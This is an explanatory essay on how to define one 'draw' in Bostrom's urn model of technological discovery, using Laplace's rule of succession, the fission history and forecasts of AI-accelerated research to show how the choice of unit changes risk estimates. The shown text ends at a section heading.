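# What counts as one draw in the urn model of technological discovery

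## Bostrom's urn and its undefined draw

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the urn model of technological discovery in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (*Global Policy*, 2019). The model compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball stands for something people might discover. Nearly everything drawn so far has been good or at least tolerable. But the urn may also hold a black ball, Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and people who keep drawing may eventually pull it out.

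This picture is easily turned into an estimate of the yearly risk from invention, which is the number of draws in a year multiplied by the chance that one draw brings out a black ball. If AI systems do research, they multiply the number of draws per year and therefore the risk.

To count draws, we have to decide what one draw is. It could be a year of research, a published paper, an invention, a new ability to do something, or the opening of a new field. These counts differ enormously, and AI might not raise them all by the same factor. Bostrom could leave the unit undefined because he offered the urn as a metaphor, but anyone who wants to calculate with it has to choose one.

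### Colours and luck

White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray balls are moderately harmful ones or mixed blessings. Humanity can take balls out but cannot put them back. Bostrom thinks that no civilization has yet destroyed itself with its own invention, and he attributes this to luck because he sees no sign that people have been especially careful.

The claim that we have just been lucky so far depends on how many draws there have been. If each draw carries a 1% chance of a black ball, ten clean draws in a row would happen about 90% of the time. A thousand clean draws in a row would happen only about once in 23,000 tries, so it would be reasonable to conclude that the 1% figure was wrong.

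The formal version of Bostrom's hypothesis defines "destroys" as killing at least 15% of the world's population, or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom also makes a ball's colour depend on the state of the world. A black ball devastates a civilization that remains in what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing illegal things, no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. The same technology might not do such damage in a world with far stronger policing and global governance. Bostrom leaves open whether the urn holds a black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

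### What the balls stand for

Bostrom fills the urn with "possible ideas, discoveries, technological inventions", which are different kinds of things. One invention can use dozens of ideas, and one idea can contribute to hundreds of inventions, so counting ideas gives a different total from counting inventions.

A little later, Bostrom writes that "with each act of invention, we reach into the urn anew", which makes a draw an event that somebody performs on a particular day. He then states his formal hypothesis without mentioning balls. If technological development continues, he writes, "a set of capabilities will at some point be attained" that makes devastation extremely likely by default, and a set can be dangerous even when no capability in it is dangerous alone.

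Bostrom also uses "technology" in its broadest sense. Scientific ideas, institutional designs, organizational techniques, ideologies, concepts and memes all qualify as potential black balls. This is reasonable for thinking about everything that might go wrong, but it makes draws impossible to count in practice, because nobody keeps a full record of new ideologies or memes.

Bostrom defines his four types of vulnerability just as loosely. Two depend on "some technology", either one so destructive and easy to use that a few malicious people could cause devastation, or one that causes devastation by accident. The other two depend on "some level of technology" at which powerful states have reason to use their weapons, or at which millions of people each do a little damage that adds up. A level of technology can depend on several balls at once, as in his "safe first strike" scenario. Bostrom imagines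 that somebody finds an easy way to track missile submarines, that nuclear weapons are more fragile than they really are, and that missile launches are very hard to detect. Whichever superpower shot first would then have a huge advantage. The danger comes from the combination, and the submarine tracker might well be a gray ball in a world with sturdier warheads.

### Four repairs to the urn

Bostrom knows that the plain urn is too simple. He wants to recommend slowing down dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, but he points out that this advice makes little sense if nobody can predict anything about a ball's colour before drawing it. He therefore suggests changes to the model, each of which affects the count of draws.

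If the balls in the urn have textures and rough ones tend to be darker, researchers get a hint of a ball's color before they draw it. The number of draws then no longer determines the risk by itself. A thousand draws by people who let go of rough balls are safer than a thousand by people who ignore texture, and much safer than a thousand by people who look for rough balls. A useful measure would have to count the draws of each texture separately.

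He also imagines strings or elastic bands between some of the balls, so that one pull drags out several. The number of pulls can then differ from the number of balls drawn. If each pull counts as one draw, its hazard must combine the hazards of all the balls on the string. Counting each ball as a draw instead requires knowing how many came out, including those that nobody has looked at yet.

Bostrom also supposes that the urn is highly tubular, because some technologies have to come before others. No society flies jets while still relying on flint axes, for example. In a tube, people can reach only the balls near the opening. The balls they have already taken are a sample of the top layers, and people may learn little from it about the layers underneath. Statisticians would say the draws are not exchangeable, meaning that their order matters. Drawing faster also means something different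 in a tubular urn, because it takes people sooner to layers no one has reached.

Finally, Bostrom replaces the single careful hand with "a throng of scuffling prospectors". More hands add draws only when they pick different balls, and rival researchers very often pick the same one. A crowd also makes textures less useful, since someone else can still draw a ball that one cautious person leaves in the urn.

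### The accounting identity

The estimate itself is one line:

hazard per year = draws per year × hazard per draw

The product is the expected number of black balls in a year. When it is small, it is also very nearly the chance of drawing at least one. With a hundred draws at 1% each, the expected number is one, but the chance of at least one is about 63% if the draws are independent. "Hazard per draw" has to mean the average over the year's draws. This makes the equation true by definition, so it cannot be used to work out how dangerous the world is.

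The left side does not depend on the unit, because the world is equally dangerous whether people count papers or patents. If each new capability takes a hundred papers, then switching from capabilities to papers multiplies the draws by a hundred and divides the hazard per draw by a hundred. A figure for one factor is therefore useless without the unit. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay that criticizes Bostrom's paper, gives about 1 in 500 million as a reasonable upper bound on the ratio of black balls to white, but does not state the unit. That ratio implies a yearly hazard of about 1% if the world makes five million draws a year, and one in ten million if it makes fifty.

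Suppose research speeds up so that papers per year increase tenfold but new capabilities per year only double. If the hazard per capability stays constant, the yearly hazard doubles and the hazard per paper falls to a fifth of what it was. If the hazard per paper stays constant, the yearly hazard increases tenfold and each capability becomes five times as dangerous on average. Whenever two units have different multipliers, at most one can keep a constant hazard per draw. Anyone who argues that ten times the draws means ten times the risk is therefore assuming that the hazard per draw stays constant for the unit they chose.

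Drawing more balls can even lower the risk. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* describes an urn with two balls, one black and one white, where the white ball is an antidote to the black. People who draw one ball at a time are ruined half the time, when the black ball comes first, but people who draw both at once always have the antidote. The essay concludes that if every black ball has an antidote, drawing more balls per pull reduces the danger.

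The argument is valid for that urn, but it depends heavily on the antidotes. Bostrom suspects that there may be no protective technology against nuclear weapons, for instance. And a vaccine discovered in the same week as a plague would still have to be given to everyone. Still, the example shows that nobody can assume the hazard per draw stays fixed when the number of draws changes.

### How AI enters

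The claim that AI multiplies draws combines Bostrom's urn with separate forecasts about AI and research. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, discuss a century of progress compressed into a decade, and list highly destructive technologies among the resulting challenges. The research group Epoch AI, in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), quotes Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a vast population of superhuman AI agents will probably invent technologies "radically faster than humans could on our own". These forecasts are about the speed of research and invention, and converting that speed into a number of balls requires defining what counts as one draw.

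Michael Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) is closer to the urn model. He argues that the basic danger of artificial superintelligence is that it confers great power and lowers the barriers to making dangerous things, whether or not the system goes out of control. He connects this to Bostrom's hypothesis through "recipes for ruin", his term for simple, easily executed ways of causing immense destruction.

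Part of what Nielsen describes is more draws, but lower barriers can also darken a ball drawn long ago, making an old technology more dangerous. If an AI system walks an amateur through a procedure that used to take a specialist laboratory, the world becomes more dangerous even though there may be no new idea, paper or invention. Whether that is a draw depends on the unit. It is one if we count capabilities, because a new kind of actor can now carry out the procedure, but not if we count papers.

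### The candidate units

Five units have a serious claim to be the draw.

- A year of research effort, whether of the whole world or of one researcher. Its appeal is that the risk arises because people are searching, and effort measures searching directly, without anyone having to judge what they found.
- A paper. Discoveries become available to others mostly through publication, and papers come with dates and authors.
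- An invention, which in practice usually means a patent or an entry on somebody's list of important inventions. This is the closest to Bostrom's "act of invention".
- A capability, meaning something that a given kind of actor can do at a stated cost and reliability. Bostrom's formal hypothesis is about capabilities, and it is hard to see how anything could devastate civilization until somebody is able to do something with it.
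- A new design space, meaning a family of possible inventions that one discovery makes reachable. If balls come out on strings, this is the unit that counts whole strings.

### Nuclear fission, 1933 to 1945

Bostrom's leading example is fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Twelve years later the United States destroyed two cities with atomic bombs. Bostrom treats all of this as a single ball, and he calls it gray because a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to make. If a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough, the ball would have been black.

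The episode is much bigger if we count papers. Turner (1940) reviewed the subject in *Reviews of Modern Physics* that January. *Louis Turner's Review of Published Work on Nuclear Fission, 1934-1940* (2013), by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books, reprints his list of 133 references. Twenty-nine date from 1934 to 1938 and 104 from 1939. Some entries cover several papers (Philip Abelson's covers four), so the number of papers is higher than 133.

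Many of those papers concerned the same ball. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) describes how six laboratories confirmed the splitting of uranium. Otto Frisch did so with a physical experiment in Copenhagen, and about twelve days later, on 25 January 1939, a team at Columbia University did so too, without knowing of his result. Groups at the Carnegie Institution and Johns Hopkins followed on 28 January. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's laboratory in Paris also confirmed it, as did Berkeley, where Luis Alvarez had read the news in the *San Francisco Chronicle*.

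Counting papers as draws is also misleading because the count fell just as the danger grew. Turner wrote just before research on the subject became secret, as JF Ptak Science Books notes. The open literature was busiest in 1939, when nobody could build a bomb, and dried up while people were building one.

Counting each patent as one draw gives a handful of draws, at odd times. Szilard filed several British applications from the spring of 1934 onward, including one on a neutron chain reaction, which he assigned to the British Admiralty to keep it from being published. He filed that patent more than four years before anyone recognized fission. It was also wrong about the material. Badash and colleagues explain that Szilard thought beryllium would sustain the reaction. At the end of 1938 he asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, and a month later, when news of fission arrived, he cabled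 London to ignore his letter. With the American reactor patent he later shared with Enrico Fermi, the total is perhaps five.

Counted as a capability, the atomic bomb is one draw, dated 1945. But the Hiroshima bomb used enriched uranium and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium, so counting each route to a bomb separately gives two draws. Also counting the first controlled chain reaction, on 2 December 1942, gives three.

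If each draw is a design space, there is again only one draw, but it happened earlier, with the discovery of nuclear fission in the winter of 1938–39. That discovery brought reactors, bombs and the mass production of radioactive elements for medicine within reach at the same time. Several physicists recognized this within weeks. Philip Morrison later used the single word "bombs" to sum up his reaction as a graduate student at Berkeley.

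Even the date of the discovery is hard to fix. Holden, in *A Brief History of the Delayed Discovery of Nuclear Fission*, points out that experimenters first split uranium in 1934 and that a paper suggesting fission as the explanation came out almost at once. Nobody took the suggestion seriously, including the paper's author, and it was another five years before anyone understood what had happened. In terms of the urn, the experimenters had drawn the ball years before anyone looked at it.

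To see how these counts affect the estimate, suppose the whole episode had a 1% chance of producing a black ball. The 1% figure is arbitrary and used only for illustration.

| Unit | Draws in the fission episode | Average hazard per draw |
|---|---|---|
| Papers (Turner's references, to the end of 1939) | 133 | about 1 in 13,300 |
| Patents (Szilard's) | perhaps 5 | about 1 in 500 |
| Capabilities (a working bomb) | 1 | 1 in 100 |
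| Design spaces (nuclear engineering) | 1 | 1 in 100 |

Every row multiplies out to the same 1%, but the rows lead to different predictions. Suppose 1930s physicists had had AI assistants and had written ten times as many papers on uranium. Someone who counts papers and holds the hazard per paper fixed would expect a risk of 10%. Someone who counts capabilities would look at what the extra papers led to. If they were sixty confirmations of fission instead of six, there is still one bomb and the risk is still 1%. If they brought the bomb forward, shortening the twelve years to six, the total risk is the same but the risk per year doubles.

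The extra papers might also have led somewhere new. Bostrom says researchers should leave laser isotope separation alone because it might make it possible to enrich uranium with less energy or a smaller plant. Ten times as many papers could have turned up such a shortcut decades early. Counting by capability, this would have added only one draw. But it would have reduced the effort required from that of two governments to something a much poorer actor could afford, and that draw could have been worse than all the others combined.

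## Counting years or research effort

The simplest way to count draws is by time or research effort, regardless of what is found. A draw could be a year of history, a year of one researcher's work, or a fixed sum spent on laboratories.

Counting years or research effort has several advantages. It doesn't require judging whether each project was worthwhile, just as road safety statisticians divide deaths by kilometres driven without judging each trip. A count of researcher-years also includes secret work, such as the wartime bomb project, which is missing from the open literature on fission. It includes failed searches too, which seems right because they could have turned up something terrible.

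Research effort is also the quantity AI increases most directly. A company with more chips can run more copies of a system that does research, which increases effort before it increases the number of papers, inventions or other outputs.

### Harling's four answers

In 2020 Robert Harling built a simple model of Bostrom's urn and used it to estimate the chance of a black ball in the next century. With one draw per year and 10,000 years of history without a black ball, he got about 1%. Using only the last 250 years, he got 28%. Counting person-years, so that each person alive for a year adds one draw, gave 62%, and counting gross domestic product gave 90%.

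The same clean record supports answers anywhere from 1% to 90%. Harling conjectured that the size of the unit cancels out, so that counting months instead of years would not change the answer. A short proof shows that this is true under the assumptions of his model, so under those assumptions the spread must come from something else.

### Why the size of the unit cancels

Suppose every draw has the same unknown hazard p, and that p has a uniform prior, meaning every value between 0 and 1 is treated as equally likely before the first draw.

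For a known p, the chance that n draws in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of p gives 1/(n + 1). In the same way, the chance that n + m draws are all clean is 1/(n + m + 1). If the first n draws have already turned out clean, the chance that the next m do too is the ratio of these numbers, (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Subtracting from one gives

chance of at least one black ball in the next m draws = m / (n + m + 1)

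*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) gives the same formula in its history of the subject. For a single future draw, it becomes 1/(n + 2), which is the rule of succession, Pierre-Simon Laplace's formula for the chance of an event on the next trial. Laplace's own example was the sunrise. He believed that the sun had risen for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and as *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* recounts, he put the chance that it would fail to rise tomorrow at 1 in 1,826,215.

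Now write r for the future-to-past ratio, m/n. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by n turns it into r/(1 + r + 1/n), and when n is large this is very close to

r / (1 + r)

Counting months instead of years multiplies both n and m by twelve and leaves r unchanged. With 250 years behind us and 100 ahead, the chance of drawing a black ball is 28.49% if we count years, 28.56% if we count months and 28.57% if we count days. This is Harling's conjecture.

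The length of a trial cancels out only when the record is long. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) warns that Laplace's rule is sensitive to the definition of a trial, and gives an example with no record at all. When a conference at Dartmouth College founded the field of AI in 1956, Laplace's rule with yearly trials would have given a 50% chance of human-level AI within one year and 91% within ten. If the people there had counted each day as a trial, the chance within a year would have been 365/366. When n is zero, only the 1 in the denominator keeps the chance below 100%, and that 1 stands for a year in one calculation and a day in the other, a difference that hardly matters after 250 years.

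The proof treats each draw like a fresh toss of the same coin, whereas Bostrom's balls never go back into the urn. This difference is harmless for an ordinary urn, because draws without replacement are still exchangeable. If every possible number of black balls in the urn is equally likely at the start, the formula holds exactly until the urn is empty. It doesn't cover Bostrom's tubular urn, where some balls are out of reach until people have taken others.

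### What sets the ratio

So Harling's answers differ because r differs. The values of r for person-years and GDP below come from working backwards from his results.

| What Harling counted | r | Chance of a black ball in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| Years, over 10,000 years of history | 0.01 | about 1% |
| Years, over 250 years of history | 0.4 | 28% |
| Person-years | about 1.6 | 62% |
| GDP | about 9 | 90% |

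Counting person-years weights each year by its population, and counting GDP weights each year by its output. Population and output have both grown enormously, so both methods give less weight to the past and more to the future than counting years does.

Anything that has always grown by about 2.3% a year multiplies its running total by ten every century, so r for the next century is always nine. The number of researchers has grown faster, and MacAskill and Moorhouse use 4% a year. If that had always been the rate and it continued, counting researcher-years would give a 32% chance of a black ball in the next decade and 98% in the next century, without any contribution from AI.

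MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, that the effective number of researchers worldwide grew about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020. If the running total of research grew by the same factor, someone who applied the rule to researcher-years in 1930 would have given a 95% probability to drawing a black ball by 2020. Someone who counted years from 1770 would have given 36%. No black ball was drawn, which was about thirteen times more likely on the count of years than on the count of researcher-years. This is decent evidence against combining researcher-years with a uniform prior.

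The mathematician Augustus De Morgan noticed this oddity in 1847. Wagenmakers and colleagues quote his example, in which 100 instances have been clean, 1,000 are still to come, and the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest being clean. De Morgan said this was "at variance with all our notions". He attributed the conflict to people usually knowing more than the list of past results, and said the rule gives only a minimum for the chance that a pattern will continue.

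The formula r/(1 + r) also follows from assuming that the present is a random point in the run of draws up to the first black ball. The black ball comes within the next m draws if the n draws already made are more than n/(n + m) of the total. The chance of that is m/(n + m), which is the same formula. Choosing a unit then means choosing whether to treat the present as a random year or a random researcher-year. The risk is low with years, because a century is short compared with history, and high with researcher-years, because most of the research that will take place before 2126 hasn't happened yet.

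Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, remove the rule's remaining dependence on the unit. They assume events arrive at an unknown rate over continuous time, with a prior that is the same whether time is measured in seconds or centuries. If S events have occurred in the past, the chance of none in the coming period is 1/(1 + r) raised to the power S. For a clean record, S is zero and the formula gives zero risk, which is absurd. Adding one imaginary event to the record fixes this and makes the risk exactly r/(1 + r), with no leftover 1/n.

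This fixes the problem of choosing between days and years. It doesn't help choose between years and researcher-years, because r is different for each and the rule takes r as given. The estimate also depends heavily on the imaginary event, since the actual record contains no events to estimate a rate from.

### An urn that may hold no black balls

Nuño Sempere objected to Harling's model on the grounds that the urn might contain no black balls. A uniform prior can't express this because it spreads probability over a continuous range of hazards, which gives p = 0 a probability of zero. As the number of draws grows, the model's probability of drawing at least one black ball therefore approaches 1.

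To repair this, set aside some prior probability q for the hypothesis that there are no black balls, and keep the uniform prior for the rest. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out this kind of prior in 1932, as Wagenmakers and colleagues describe. If there are no black balls, n clean draws are certain. If there are some, the chance of n clean draws is 1/(n + 1), as in the proof above. The clean record therefore favours an empty urn (empty of black balls, that is) by a factor of n + 1, and

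odds that the urn holds any black balls = (1 − q) / (q(n + 1))

The chance of drawing a black ball in the next m draws is the probability corresponding to these odds, times m/(n + m + 1). Suppose q is 0.5, no black ball was drawn in the past 250 years, and we want the risk for the next 100. The odds are 1 to 251, so the probability that the urn holds any black balls is 1 in 252. Multiplying by 100/351, or 28.5%, gives a risk of about 0.11% for the century. This is about 1/250 of Harling's 28%, and the whole difference comes from allowing a 50% chance that the urn holds no black balls.

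If the unit is instead a thousandth of a year, or roughly nine hours, there are 250,000 clean draws behind us and 100,000 ahead. The ratio r is still 0.4, but the odds that the urn holds any black balls are now 1 to 250,001, and the risk for the century drops to about 0.0001%. The size of the unit no longer cancels, so anyone can lower the estimated risk by choosing a smaller unit, such as a second, even though nothing in the world has changed.

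The same thing happens with the sunrise. Under Laplace's rule, the chance that the sun fails to rise tomorrow shrinks like 1/n after n sunrises. If half the prior probability is on "the sun always rises", that chance is 1/(n + 2)², which lowers Laplace's estimate from 1 in 1.8 million to about 1 in 3.3 trillion.

A uniform prior on the hazard per draw is a different assumption for each choice of unit. The average expected hazard is 50% per year if a draw is a year, and 50% per nine hours if a draw is a nine-hour period. A world as dangerous as the second would almost never survive for 250 years, so our world's survival is overwhelming evidence that it is not that kind of world. The safe urn is favored because the alternative was so implausible to begin with.

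*Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* raises a related objection to the uniform prior, which treats a probability between 0 and 0.0001 as being as likely as one between 0.3456 and 0.3457. Many processes succeed only in rare edge cases, but it is hard to think of many that succeed 34.56% of the time. Black balls, if there are any, look like rare edge cases.

The very low figures also depend on which alternative a safe urn is compared with. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, revisit an argument by the philosopher Karl Popper. When two hypotheses predict the evidence equally well, the evidence can't change the odds between them. The paper compares "all swans are white" with "all swans are black, except in Raleigh, where they are all white". If people look for swans only in Raleigh, seeing a million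 white ones doesn't change the odds between these hypotheses.

The hypotheses "there are no black balls" and "there are no black balls in the layers people have reached so far" both make the clean record certain, so no number of clean draws can favour one over the other. The 0.11% figure estimates the risk from black balls that people could have drawn at any time in the last 250 years. It does not cover black balls further down, which faster research would bring within reach.

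### Selection effects

Sempere also objected that the clean record is partly a selection effect. If a black ball had killed everyone, nobody would be around to count draws, so survivors always find a clean record, however lucky they were.

In the extreme case, we were bound to see n clean draws whatever the hazard was, so seeing them teaches us nothing about p and we keep our prior. Under a uniform prior, the chance of a black ball in the next m draws is then m/(m + 1), which is 99% for a hundred yearly draws. Nobody should believe this number, but it shows that Laplace's rule would predict disaster almost immediately without the clean record to moderate it.

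How much the objection matters depends on what a black ball does. A disaster that only just met Bostrom's 15% threshold would leave 85% of people alive to remember it. A record with no disaster of that size is therefore evidence, because we could easily have survived to see a different record. The objection is much stronger for black balls that kill everybody. A careful version of Harling's estimate would treat the two kinds separately and use the clean record to bound the risk of the survivable kind.

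Allowing for the possibility that the urn has no black balls cuts the estimate by a factor of hundreds or more, while allowing for selection effects raises it. There is no reason to expect the two adjustments to cancel.

### Davidson's trials

Tom Davidson ran into most of these problems in his 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which estimates when somebody will build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He treats AI research as a series of trials that have all failed so far. A trial corresponds to a draw from the urn and a success to a black ball, so the same mathematics applies directly.

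Using Laplace's rule with one trial per year since 1956, Davidson calculated a 20% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. He thought this was far too high, mainly because the rule assumes a 50% chance of success on the very first trial. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* makes the same criticism of using the rule for any unprecedented event, and recommends a lower starting probability based on common sense or comparable cases.

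Davidson therefore makes the first-trial probability an input. If it is 1/X, then after n failures the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(X + n). Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2. Davidson looked at comparable cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build, and settled on a first-trial probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 per year. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, the 20% falls to 4%.

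This also repairs the prior weight on a safe urn. A first-draw hazard of 1 in 300 per year becomes about 1 in 300,000 per thousandth of a year, so the prior describes the same beliefs in either unit. After 250 years without a black ball, and with q at 0.5, the risk over the next century is about 5.4% with both units, compared with 0.11% under the uniform prior counted in years. The estimate no longer depends on the size of the unit, but it depends very heavily on the first-draw hazard, which somebody has to choose. Davidson could look up how long other ambitious technologies took, but there is no similar list of black balls because, by Bostrom's account, nobody has ever drawn one.

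Davidson also tried different kinds of trial. Epoch AI summarises the ones he used.

- One calendar year.
- A 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years that people have ever spent on AI.
- A 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power that anyone has used to develop an AI system.

His central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power. The estimates rise because he expected research and computing to grow quickly, which puts more trials in the same sixteen years. The difference again comes from the future-to-past ratio, though the spread is much narrower than Harling's.

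Part of the reason is that Davidson counts percentage increases in research effort, not absolute amounts. Each trial is a 1% increase, so it takes one researcher-year when a field has already used 100, and 10,000 when it has used a million. This assumes that later effort achieves less than earlier effort, an assumption that matters a great deal for AI.

Davidson combines several kinds of trial. He gives each an initial weight, along with a 10% weight on AGI being impossible, and then adjusts the weights according to how surprising each one makes the failures so far. His overall estimate is 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. The same method would suit the urn, and the thirteen-to-one comparison between years and researcher-years since 1930 is a crude version of it. The method would still require judgment, since Davidson says he set the initial weights by intuition.

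### Early draws

The most basic complaint about these models is that they give every draw the same chance of success. Critics of Davidson's report made this point in online comments, one using the example of the electric light bulb. Inventors in ancient Greece could have worked on it for centuries without success. In the early nineteenth century Humphry Davy could make a wire glow, but the materials were not good enough for a lasting lamp. By the time Thomas Edison started, dozens of working designs existed. On this view, the chance per attempt was practically zero for a very long time and then rose steeply once the prerequisites were in place, so the average over all attempts is no guide to the chance for any one of them.

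Another commenter answered that Edison's search was a lottery. He tried thousands of plant materials for the filament, and each attempt had about the same chance of working. If he had tested carbonized cotton thread first, he would have finished early.

Both are right, but about different stretches of time. Edison's filaments were like draws from an ordinary urn because the prerequisites didn't change much while he was testing them, but over two thousand years the prerequisites changed completely. The objection applies a little less to a search for black balls than to a search for the light bulb, because somebody could stumble on any of several disasters. But a Neolithic farmer couldn't have stumbled on a nuclear weapon or an engineered virus, and Harling's 1% relies on counting thousands of years of such farmers as evidence of safety.

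The obvious remedy is to start the count later, which alone raises Harling's figure from 1% to 28%. Davidson calls the starting point the regime start-time, the date before which we learn very little from failure about later chances. He also tried giving ancient years less weight, in proportion to the population or the economic growth of the time. With those weights, moving the start date made little difference to his AGI forecast. In the urn model, weighting by population means counting person-years instead of years, and this raises the figure to 62%. The start date and the unit are therefore related choices, because both determine how much a quiet century in the distant past should reassure us. That depends on whether the hazard per draw has stayed the same.

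### How much AI could multiply effort

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the most detailed forecast in units of research effort. They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that once AI systems contribute as much research as all human researchers combined, which they call human parity, AI research effort will keep growing at least 25-fold a year if current trends continue.

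The 25-fold figure is the product of two trends. The computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. If developers use both gains to run more copies, the population of AI researchers grows 25-fold a year. Better techniques for getting work out of a finished model could raise that to 75-fold. Developers could also run smarter systems instead of more copies.

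These rates come from early 2025, and MacAskill and Moorhouse don't assume they will last. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop getting bigger, AI systems don't speed up AI research in a self-sustaining loop, and effort grows only fivefold each year after parity. Over a decade, this still multiplies total research effort by about ten million.

If each researcher-year is a draw with a fixed hazard, ten million times as much research effort would be catastrophic. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that increase to produce just over three centuries of technological progress in ten years, not ten million times as much technology. They calculate that effort has to rise about 600-fold to produce one century of progress in a decade.

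### Diminishing returns to effort

The enormous gap between effort and progress comes from two kinds of diminishing returns.

When more researchers work at the same time, more of them duplicate each other's work, like the six laboratories that confirmed fission. Economists model this by raising research effort to an exponent, λ. MacAskill and Moorhouse take λ to be 0.75, following Bloom and colleagues, so 100 times the effort in a single year makes research about 30 times faster. In the urn model, this corresponds to several researchers drawing the same ball.

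The other is that researchers use up the easy ideas, so each further improvement takes more work. Bloom and colleagues found this pattern when they compared research effort with technological progress. The number of researchers grew about 20-fold while the rate of progress stayed roughly constant. In the urn model, the balls near the top are gone and people have to reach further down.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put both effects into one equation:

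growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and they set it at 2.4. When the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year, which they define as ordinary progress.

The 600-fold figure is the product of two increases in research effort. To make technology advance ten times as fast right away, effort has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, because of the crowding. To keep up that pace for ten years while ideas get harder to find, effort then has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by 1.4^10, or about 29. Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives a little over 600.

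This may be too pessimistic about AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Ekerdt and Wu suggesting that about half of the apparent crowding among humans arises because the most able people become researchers first, so later recruits are less productive. The millionth copy of an AI system is as able as the first, so λ could be closer to 1 for AI. But this may also be too optimistic, because much research consists of waiting for experiments, and extra thinking can't make a drug trial finish sooner. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a more pessimistic equation in which progress rises only with the logarithm of effort. Ten million times the effort then makes progress about 13 times as fast, even if ideas never get harder to find. They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, because some fields need few experiments and AI systems could design much better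 ones.

These forecasts lead to very different risks depending on what we count. The table below applies Laplace's rule, with its uniform prior, to the coming decade. For researcher-years, we assume that effort has always grown by 4% a year, so all past research equals about 25 years of work at today's rate. A smooth 600-fold rise in effort would add about 940 such years, which makes r about 37. For progress, we count each year's worth of ordinary progress as a draw, with 250 draws so far.

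| Research effort over the next decade | Risk, counting researcher-years | Risk, counting years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 4% a year | 32% | 4% |
| Rises 600-fold | 97% | 28% |
| Rises ten-million-fold | over 99.99% | about 55% |

Each row uses one forecast and one clean record, but the columns give very different results. The column for progress is more believable, because a researcher who repeats somebody else's work, or spends a year failing to find one of the harder ideas, is much less likely to draw a new ball than a researcher was in 1930. A fixed hazard per researcher-year is also hard to reconcile with the findings of Bloom and colleagues, because it implies that the annual risk rose 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while technology advanced no faster.

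With Davidson's percentage trials, the columns roughly agree again. If a draw is a 1% increase in all the research people have ever done, a century at 4% growth contains about 394 draws. A decade in which effort rises 600-fold contains about 365, slightly less than a century's worth. The ten-million-fold decade contains about 1,250, or 316 years' worth at the ordinary rate. These results are very close to the one century and three centuries of progress that MacAskill and Moorhouse get from their equation, because when ideas get harder to find, each further percentage gain in technology takes roughly a fixed percentage gain in total effort. This is a better way to count effort, although the unit is then mostly a proxy for progress.

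### Measuring the effort of AI systems

Counting effort was attractive because nobody had to judge results, but AI largely removes this advantage. AI systems don't work standard working hours, and a count of chips or running copies leaves out how capable the system is. MacAskill and Moorhouse define AI effort by the number of human researchers who would contribute as much, which means someone has to assess the contribution before counting the effort.

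Ability can matter far more than numbers. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess against "the world", with four strong players suggesting moves and tens of thousands of people voting on them. Kasparov won, though a prediction based on the number of players would have favored the world.

Converting AI output into researcher-years can give odd results. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to match what AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, produced in one year. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 150 million researcher-years, or about 15 years of work by all of the world's roughly ten million researchers. If each researcher-year is a draw, AlphaFold made as many draws in one year as all of science makes in 15. But AlphaFold did one kind of task about 200 million times, and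 it is hard to believe that this carried anything like the risk of 15 years of research in every field.

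## Counting papers

A year of research can end without a useful result. Counting papers leaves out most of these failed searches because it includes only work that somebody thought worth writing up.

### The case for papers

A paper has a date, named authors and an entry in a public database, and databases cover research worldwide. *Quantity versus quality in publication activity* (2023), a study of regional research output, treats the journal article as a "convenient unit of analysis" that is less ambiguous than any measure of quality.

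A better reason is that publication makes knowledge available to people who didn't discover it. If only one careful laboratory knows a dangerous method, malicious people elsewhere can't use it until the laboratory publishes it. Nobody can then take it back, just as nobody can put a ball back in the urn.

A single paper can be enough to count as a draw if it gives a complete method and the materials are cheap. It then doesn't matter much whether anyone writes a second. This makes the paper a very natural unit for counting what Nielsen calls recipes for ruin.

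### How many papers there are

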